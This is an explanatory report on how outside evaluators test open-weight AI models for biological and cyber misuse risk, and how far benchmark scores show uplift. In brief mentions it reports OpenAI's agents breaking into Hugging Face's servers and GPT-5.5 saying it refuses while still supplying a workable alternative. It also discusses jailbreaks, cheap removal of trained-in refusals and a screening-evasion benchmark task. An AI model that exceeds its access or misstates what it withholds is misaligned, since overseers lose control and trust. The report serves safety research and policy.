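# Independent evaluations of open-weight AI models: what model-only benchmarks show about uplift

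## Open-weight models, outside evaluators and the meaning of uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that the model learns during training. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China have published the weights of leading models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have published the weights of some of their models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet.

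Government institutes, non-profit groups and security companies often test powerful open-weight models within weeks of release, largely to see whether they could help someone cause serious harm with biology or computers. Almost all of these tests give tasks to the model alone. Policymakers and journalists then treat the scores as evidence of uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can achieve. The scores don't measure uplift directly, and how closely the two are related is an empirical question.

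### Models, tests and uplift

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer it because most releases leave out the training data and pipeline. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a developer, so it is partly a developer's own account. A checkpoint is one exact saved set of weights, which can be identified by a revision number or file hash. One product name may cover several checkpoints, such as a full-precision version and a smaller one that takes less compute to run, and anyone who trains a downloaded copy further creates a new checkpoint.

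A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a benchmark called CTF-Archive, which contains 285 hacking puzzles and is scored by the percentage the model solves. For tasks that take many steps, the evaluator also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, a number of turns and a budget. Elicitation covers the prompts, settings and effort used to draw out a model's best performance, and it can change the score by itself. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A benchmark result therefore describes a checkpoint in a particular harness with particular elicitation, even when headlines report it under a product name.

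Measuring uplift requires comparing how people perform with and without help. Suppose forty people have identical broken washing machines and an afternoon to fix them. Twenty may search the internet, and the other twenty may also telephone a repair technician. If the first group fixes nine machines and the second fixes twelve, the technician's uplift is three machines in twenty, or 15 percentage points. If the technician instead works alone on twenty of the machines and repairs nineteen, her 95% success rate is a valid measure of her own ability, like a model's benchmark score. Calculating the 15-point uplift from that rate would also require knowing how many machines the owners could fix without her and how much of her advice they could follow.

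Some definitions of uplift don't involve comparing two groups of people. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, defines it in CTC Sentinel (2026) as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. His team uses software to run equivalent web searches, pools what a competent person would have found, and grades the difference between that and the model's response. This gives the test a sensible baseline, which many tests lack, but it compares only texts. Hadley reports that about a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search, but the test did not measure how many readers could have used that assistance.

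A related term, marginal risk, uses a different baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the extent to which releasing an open-weight model raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. A new model might give a novice much more help than a search engine and still add very little marginal risk if an equally good model is already available for download.

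### What changes when the weights are public

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing gpt-oss-120b, existing copies would still work. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not patch those copies itself, and downstream users might not adopt the new one.

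The developer also cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on private hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because those users were sending requests to Anthropic's own systems.

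Open-weight models can have two kinds of safeguards. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a host runs around the model to screen its inputs and outputs. They are not part of the weights. A developer can ship filters alongside a release, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Casper and colleagues agree that users can trivially disable them. The second kind is refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, which every copy of the model includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, because the user can retrain or edit the model directly. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the non-profit institute RAND, said in a RAND interview that her team had found such tampering "pretty trivial and low-cost".

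Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. They add that one such actor can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Hadley notes that models stripped of their safeguards may perform measurably worse than the originals, so an original model's benchmark score may overstate the stripped version's ability.

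The same freedom has uses that few people would object to. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

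### Who does the testing

With closed models, an outside evaluator's independence depends first on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where evaluators can only send queries and read the outputs, from white-box access, where they can inspect the model's internals and retrain it. Companies usually grant black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the evaluation group Apollo had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

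Publishing the weights gives white-box access to anyone with enough hardware, without a deadline or the need for permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers without querying Z.ai's service. However, this access comes after release, when the developer can no longer act on what the evaluator finds. CAISI also did not use its access fully, since it tested no version of GLM-5.2 with the trained-in refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

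Some outside evaluators get access before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Swiss model's developers gave release candidates to a private security company, a defence ministry research campus and the federal laboratory for chemical and biological threats. Z.ai arranged for vetted security partners to test GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in controlled settings before it published the weights. Such access can still change a release decision, but the developer chooses the examiners.

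Evaluators' funding and motives vary more than their access does. CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies and sell nothing, but they belong to states with a stake in the AI race, and CAISI's charts plot American and Chinese models as separate frontiers. Their coverage of models before release is also uneven. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the American government's voluntary pre-release review apparently excludes open-weight models. However, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that the company was serving to customers.

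Non-profit evaluators include RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and SaferAI, which has tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. They have no model to sell, but they depend on funders. Hadley complains that philanthropic money in AI safety comes from a small set of funders preoccupied with catastrophic risk, and that fraud and radicalisation therefore get too little attention. He has his own interest here, since he runs a counter-terrorism benchmark, so far self-funded, and recommends that specialists build more of them. His point still seems a fair explanation of why so many published tests concern pathogens and hacking, though it gives no reason to think the scores are wrong.

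Security firms have a commercial interest in publicising the failures they find. Mindgard, which helps organisations defend their AI systems, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to abandon its restrictions and then described the result in lurid detail. CBS News carried the story. Such a demonstration may be entirely accurate, but it also advertises the firm's services. It shows that a failure is possible, without establishing how often it happens or whether the output would have helped anybody.

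Developers also test their rivals' open-weight models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, partly through external evaluations from SecureBio. OpenAI stood to benefit from the finding that comparable models were already available, since that lowers the marginal risk of releasing another. But according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI retrained its own model to maximise its dangerous capabilities and left the rival models unchanged, which if anything exaggerates what gpt-oss would add.

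### Few releases get tests designed for open weights

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed for RAND how developers and others had evaluated the open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing practice developed around closed models and misses the risks specific to open ones. They propose a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and check 37 model families against four of them, PE1 to PE4. Most families fulfilled none of the four, and one fulfilled all of them.

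Casper, who also co-wrote the RAND review, and his colleagues argue that evaluators must test open-weight models after deliberate tampering, because a test of the released version misses what a user could turn it into. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to estimate the worst case that the weights make possible. They ask for audits with full access to the weights, comparison with existing tools and closed models, and repeat tests whenever the training, the tools or the mode of release changes materially. The Apertus team did some of this by testing versions with the refusals removed, alongside the release candidates, in scenarios with malicious users.

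This programme is demanding by current standards, but a developer could complete all of it without recruiting a single participant. It would better measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, but it would not measure how much access to the model improves what people can do.

### Why the tests leave people out

Timing explains much of this. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Thirteen days later, on 29 June, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported results from the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry. CAISI finished its much broader assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

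One laboratory trial, in which people did practical work with and without AI models, ran from June to August 2025. Its results came out in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. By then, newer models had been released. GPT-5.2, the closed model that CAISI judges similar to GLM-5.2 in overall capability, came out in December 2025, after the trial had ended but before its results were published.

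The 37 families in the RAND review appeared over 16 months, more than two a month, so an evaluator running one eight-month trial at a time would immediately fall behind. Staged release, at least as companies have practised it, does not give evaluators enough time to catch up. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July.

Evaluators face another obstacle besides speed. Guerra points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, which also requires materials, laboratory work and motivation, and that nobody can easily test the whole path. Evaluators therefore rely on what she calls "snapshots".

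The length of trials is a weaker objection to them when the model is open-weight. A trial that reports after eight months is too late to inform the release of the model it studied, and if the model is closed, the developer may already have withdrawn it. An open-weight model can still be downloaded, so if the trial shows that people achieve more with it, the finding still applies to a model anyone can run. Evaluators could also check the quick benchmark scores of later models against that result.

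## Biology tests taken by the model alone

Evaluators test a model's ability in biology in two main ways. They give it questions with known answers, or they give it software tools and a longer computer task to finish. SecureBio has written tests of both kinds, and both AI developers and outside evaluators use them.

### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, some with images, on practical laboratory work with viruses, especially experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio concentrated on dual-use methods, which serve ordinary research but could also help someone cause harm, and left out overtly hazardous material. For each question, the model must pick every correct statement from a list, and a partly right answer gets no credit.

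An equivalent question for bakers might show a photograph of a collapsed loaf, give the recipe and list five statements about what went wrong. Someone who marks each statement true or false at random will get the whole question right about once in 32 attempts, compared with once in four on an ordinary question with four options and one right answer. Scoring 50% on VCT therefore takes much more knowledge than scoring 50% on a standard multiple-choice test.

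Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties. They may be more successful at fixing their own experiments, because in a laboratory they can run another control or ask whoever prepared the cells, which the test doesn't allow.

SecureBio modelled two text-only tests on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work on a few groups of viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes its own answer to each question, and the grader checks it against a list of points the answer must include and points it must leave out.

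LAB-Bench and WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) are public collections of multiple-choice questions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in the sciences, reports that LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 questions on practical research tasks. One part of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. WMDP has sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions cover knowledge close to what a weapons project would need, without the most dangerous details.

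BioTIER measures a model's willingness to answer. SecureBio recommends that models refuse one set of its 542 prompts and answer the other. One virology prompt in *BioTIER* (2026), labelled as close to the boundary, asks for a table comparing how cells die when different viruses infect them. A student could easily need that table, so a model that refuses everything near the boundary would be a nuisance to biologists. The BioTIER team tested Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and June 2026, then GLM-5.2 on 24 June, eight days after its release.

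### Tasks with software tools

In an agentic test, the model repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The three agentic tasks in SecureBio's ABC-Bench are to design DNA fragments that would join into a target sequence, design fragments that would get past a DNA supplier's screening, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. ABLE, also from SecureBio, has nine tasks that follow a protein-design project from plan to final selection. The model must use specialised biological AI programs such as AlphaFold3, which predicts a protein's structure.

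These tests take place entirely on a computer. In one ABLE task, the model designs a protein and other AI programs estimate whether it would have the right structure and function, but nobody makes the protein. SecureBio has expert scores for only three of the nine ABLE tasks, so comparison with people is less complete than for the question sets.

Other groups are building longer tasks that don't focus particularly on misuse. *BixBench3* (2026) covers computational biology projects on the scale of a research study. It tested 13 models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both at maximum reasoning effort. GLM-5.2's answers came from five hosting companies through a router.

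### OpenAI's worst-case study of 2025

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser.

The retrained model beat o3, then a leading closed model, by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It also fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had made training data to address that weakness. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer didn't help.

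The retrained gpt-oss usually matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and clearly better than Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking on a new troubleshooting test. On four external question sets from SecureBio, the retrained versions scored on average about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released too late to be included in the SecureBio tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

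To reach OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, a model must give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. The study did not include novices. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the threshold, so a model that mostly scored lower than o3 seemed to be below it too. That reasoning assumes that o3's rating was correct and that uplift rises and falls with scores on what OpenAI calls "proxy evaluations". OpenAI did say that it was not making a final determination of risk.

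All the rival models in the study now have successors, so its finding about what gpt-oss would add applies to the choices available in August 2025. The study is still unusual because it tested a deliberately modified model.

### Scores in 2026

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, with the service's filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio tested the later version on its four question sets and compared the results with those of leading closed and open-weight models. The comparisons below exclude questions that the other models refused.

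| Test | GPT-5.5 | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None |
| MBCT | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| HPCT | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| WCB | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

No open-weight model in the comparison beat GPT-5.5 on any of the four tests. The only models that did were closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-5.5 also outscored every human expert on the questions that expert answered, except one who answered only two WCB questions.

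Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months later. SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Evaluators typically measure a gap in months by finding the earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much the scores differ. If closed models improve slowly on a test for a while, a gap of a few points could amount to a year.

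GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for reference.

Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models. In an interview with RAND, Guerra described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She didn't name the models or give scores, so the size of any gap is unclear.

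Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first open-weight model, gives the most detailed recent results, covering 13 models on SecureBio's tests. On a text-only version of VCT, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52%, and Kimi K3 and the earlier Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5%. Human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection has an interest in how Beam compares with its rivals, but a developer trying to flatter its own model would be unlikely to report GLM-5.2 more than four points ahead. It also isn't obvious whether a high or a low score is more flattering on a test of dangerous knowledge.

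GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, which includes images, while GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on text-only questions. These scores therefore don't show that the open-weight model has overtaken the closed one. The two may also come from different editions of the test, since Reflection AI gives the full test as 279 questions and SecureBio counts 322. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites an evaluation of 27 models in which text-only questions already showed the main trends. That is some reason to trust Reflection's ranking of the models it tested, but there is still no way to convert a text-only score into a full one.

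Kimi K3 is newer than K2.6 but scored exactly the same, which is also odd. Moonshot's improvements may have had nothing to do with virology, or K3 may have refused more of the questions. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Noise and saturation

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on VCT. It ran the test at least ten times, and a margin that small can only describe variation between runs. The score also has sampling error, because the 322 questions are a sample of all the troubleshooting questions virologists could have written. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 2.8 percentage points. A comparison between two models can be more precise than this when both answer the same questions, but a lead of a point or two on VCT is still weak evidence that one model knows more virology than the other.

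A test is saturated when it can no longer separate the models that people want to compare. The usual sign is scores close to 100%. SecureBio's question sets have not reached that point, since GPT-5.5 still missed more than a third of the questions in each set. Some of those questions may have wrong or disputed answers, in which case the realistic maximum score is below 100%.

The comparison with experts has already saturated. Earlier OpenAI models had reached the 100th percentile of experts on MBCT, HPCT and WCB, so the percentile doesn't distinguish GPT-5.5 from them. On VCT, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached it before GPT-5.5. Evaluators can still compare how many questions models answer correctly, but one release after another will now outscore every expert tested.

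Low scores are more informative than high ones. OpenAI said in the 2025 study that a poor result on its hacking tests strongly suggests that the model lacks key skills, but a good result doesn't guarantee that it has reached the dangerous level. The same seems true of biology. When models did badly on troubleshooting questions, evaluators could argue that the models were unlikely to be much help to a novice in the laboratory. Models now do well on these questions, so evaluators can no longer make that argument.

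### Contamination and answer format

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this can make a model appear more capable than it is. Public question sets are most at risk. OpenAI deliberately trained its worst-case model on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP and on one part of LAB-Bench, so neither could serve as a fair test of that model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it on test questions, by accident or on purpose.

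Models can also solve some tasks about genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as the sequence's length, without understanding what the sequence does. The same benchmark may therefore measure knowledge of biology in one model and pattern-matching in another.

Low scores can also mislead. Researchers have used a technique called unlearning to reduce a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that the lower score is only a proxy and doesn't show that the hazardous capability is gone.

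Multiple-choice questions also show the model the right answer, so it only has to recognise it. When a person asks a model for help, there is no such list. RAND addressed this by putting its questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form when it tested whether AI agents could choose suitable biological software. VCT's all-or-nothing scoring makes guessing much harder, but the model is still given the correct statements. It is also given a clear description of the problem, written by someone who knew which details were important, whereas a novice might leave out the one detail that explains the failure.

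Open answers are closer to real use but harder to mark. Because expert grading is slow and expensive, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed automated grading for biology answers and laboratory protocols in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. However, developers train models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, so a model might learn to mention every point a marking scheme rewards without producing a protocol that anyone could follow. Having experts check a sample of the answers would catch some of these cases.

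### Refusals counted as wrong answers

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator has to decide how to score the refusal. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions, the same share that GPT-5.4 refused on HPCT, and gets 42 of the other 65 right. It scores 42% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers and 65% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 77%, depending on how hard the refused questions were.

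Counting refusals as failures makes closed models look weaker than they are, because they tend to refuse more. An open-weight model can then appear to have caught up when it has only answered more questions. Leaving refusals out can also distort comparisons. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on HPCT when refusals were left out, but it answered less than a tenth of the questions, and these may have been the easier or more innocuous ones. SecureBio reports its ABC-Bench results with and without refusals, so readers can see how much the choice affects them.

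Counting refusals as failures can badly understate the risk of an open-weight model. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, a test with long written answers about planning biological attacks, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, the model scored above the human experts. Some of the increase came from new biological skill, but the released model already had some ability that its score of zero did not reflect.

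It can even be unclear whether a model has refused. In ABLE's planning task, GPT-5.5 said in every run that it was refusing, but then often described an "alternative" workflow that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio saw the same thing in ABC-Bench, where the model partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts at one task but typically still submitted a partially correct answer. Counting refusals alone would have overstated how much the model withheld.

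### From similar scores and fewer refusals to uplift

Evaluations of open-weight models in 2026 have repeatedly produced the same pair of findings: the models score close to leading closed models, and they refuse less. It is natural to conclude that such a model may give uplift to malicious actors. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 invite this reading. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a model's safeguards matter as much as its ability. To get from the results to uplift for malicious actors, we need all of the following:

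1. GLM-5.2 does nearly as well as leading closed models on biology tasks.
2. It refuses fewer dangerous requests than they do.
3. People with access to a model this good achieve more in practice than they would with a search engine, textbooks and colleagues.
4. Some of those people intend harm and could not get equally good help from another model.

SaferAI measured the scores and the refusals. It did not measure what people achieve with the model, or what else they could have used.

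The refusal result is less decisive than it looks. Guerra's team found that removing a model's safeguards is cheap and easy, so someone able to do it would gain little from a model that never refused. GLM-5.2's willingness to answer matters more to people without the skill or patience to remove safeguards. Users can also get past the safeguards of closed models. The Next Web reports that the safety group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a malicious user can already get answers from a closed model, another model's lower refusal rate adds less than the raw comparison suggests. But the company behind a closed model can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

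The argument depends most on the premise about practical achievement, which has the least evidence behind it. SecureBio, which wrote the tests, called the relation between benchmark performance and real-world risk "an open question" in its *2025 in Review* and made it a key focus for 2026.

SecureBio's own assessment of GPT-5.5 is an example of how evaluators currently use expert judgement to estimate uplift. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in conversation with two test versions of the model. They judged that its tendency to withhold practical details probably limited uplift for novices, but that it might still help experienced people by suggesting research directions and pointing out likely bottlenecks. Their informed opinion is more useful than a percentage, but they didn't compare anyone's work with and without the model,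 and they already had the expertise that a novice lacks. Their judgement also implies that uplift depends heavily on the user, which a single benchmark score can't reflect.

Biology benchmarks aren't designed to measure intent or alternatives. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), which assessed AI models for biological, chemical and other risks, treats a model's capability as one of three elements of risk, alongside the source of the threat and the setting in which people use the model. It says stronger claims about biological risk would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

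The word "may" makes the conclusion hard to prove false but leaves it with little content, since almost any competent model may help somebody. A government could still reasonably act on the possibility, because nobody can recall published weights and the potential harm is enormous. It would be acting without knowing the size of the uplift.

Findings like these don't settle how dangerous the models are. Guerra's team had results at least as worrying as SaferAI's, yet in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) she said of AI in biology that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". These are consistent because open-weight models can be close to the best closed models while both remain below the level at which they would make a biological attack substantially easier.

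## Cyber and general capability tests taken by the model alone

Biology benchmarks stop where laboratory work would begin. Hacking happens on computers, so a cyber test can give the model the real task, such as taking control of a program or moving through a network, inside a sealed test environment. The results are fairly direct evidence of what a model can do by itself, but much weaker evidence of how much it would help a human attacker.

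### Short challenges, exploits and simulated networks

Most short challenges are capture-the-flag puzzles, such as those in CAISI's CTF-Archive. The evaluator hides a line of text, called the flag, where the model can reach it only by breaking a program's security, and the model passes if it returns the text. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. The institute judges that someone with a technical background and little security experience could solve 18 of them, and that 8 would typically take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

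An exploit is code that lets an attacker make use of a software flaw. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model also receives the patch that fixed each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It can earn up to 16 "capability flags" per flaw, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the target. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without producing an exploit that takes over the machine.

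The third kind of test is a simulated network, or cyber range. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Irregular, a security research company, has a comparable suite of multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench. Irregular also runs short "Atomic Tasks" and FrontierCyber, in which the model looks for unknown flaws in real products.

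Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most cyber benchmarks check only the outcome, because there are usually many ways to break into a system. Whether a model captured the flag is less open to dispute than an examiner's mark on a written biology answer. But a model may capture the flag without using the skill being tested, so some evaluators also audit the transcripts.

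### How CAISI turns many scores into one

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

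Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves the task is one half. This probability rises towards 1 as the model gets better and falls towards 0 as the task gets harder. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best match the models' successes and failures on the tasks.

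The formula is easier to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Since 1 − p equals e^−(θ − δ) / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), dividing p by it leaves

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When models A and B attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θA − δ) / e^(θB − δ), which equals e^(θA − θB). The difficulty, δ, cancels out, so a given gap in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

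CAISI sets the scale so that a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. A gap of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400), so 200 points multiply them by √10, or about 3.16. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3.16 to 1 and solves the task 3.16/4.16 of the time, or about 76%. If the weaker model solves a task only 10% of the time, a model 200 points higher solves it about 26% of the time.

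DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 199 points, almost exactly the gap in the example. It trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve around 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

In this one-parameter model, tasks differ only in difficulty, so the stronger AI model should be more likely to succeed on every task. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, and much lower on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63%) and on CTF-Archive (32% against 46%). Rankings can also reverse within one field. In tests by CAISI (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%), but lost to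 it on another, Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). An overall capability score averages over these reversals, so it depends on which benchmarks are included.

### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. It was level with GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks, but both sets of scores could be accurate.

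Readers could reasonably distrust CAISI's version, even apart from its government's stake in the AI race. In PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, the model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The test is CAISI's own and isn't public, so outsiders can't rerun it or check whether its tasks are fair. CAISI also gave each of the five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in its results table, so this one benchmark, on which V4 Pro did poorly, may have counted for as much as three on which it did well.

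CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance. That rules out the most serious suspicion, that someone looked at the scores and kept the unflattering ones, but a suite fixed in advance can still favour certain skills. The suite also changes over time. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, three months later, include ExploitBench but no abstract reasoning test.

Keeping a benchmark private does guard against contamination, and it can't explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive, which is public. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks.

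Private tests don't always favour American models. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) describes an internal test in which models must find and exploit flaws the testers had already discovered, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, beat Opus 4.6 on it. This is a single test that outsiders can't check, but it weakens the claim that Chinese models do well only on public benchmarks.

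The harness can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Tencent (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 solved 84.0% of CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,506 tasks that involve triggering known software flaws, inside Tencent's system of cooperating agents. Z.ai had published 68.7% for the same model in a different harness. Tencent was promoting its product, and it had to correct its protocol after an earlier version gave the agents feedback from the patched program. If the final figure is right, the odds of success were about 2.4 times as high in Tencent's system, with no change to the weights. If all the tasks were equally hard, that difference would equal roughly 150 points on CAISI's scale, most of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

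### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July assessment found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on hacking. Opus 4.6 is newer than GPT-5.2, the model GLM-5.2 matched overall. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent. CAISI tested the closed models (the last three columns) with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off, so their scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

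| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
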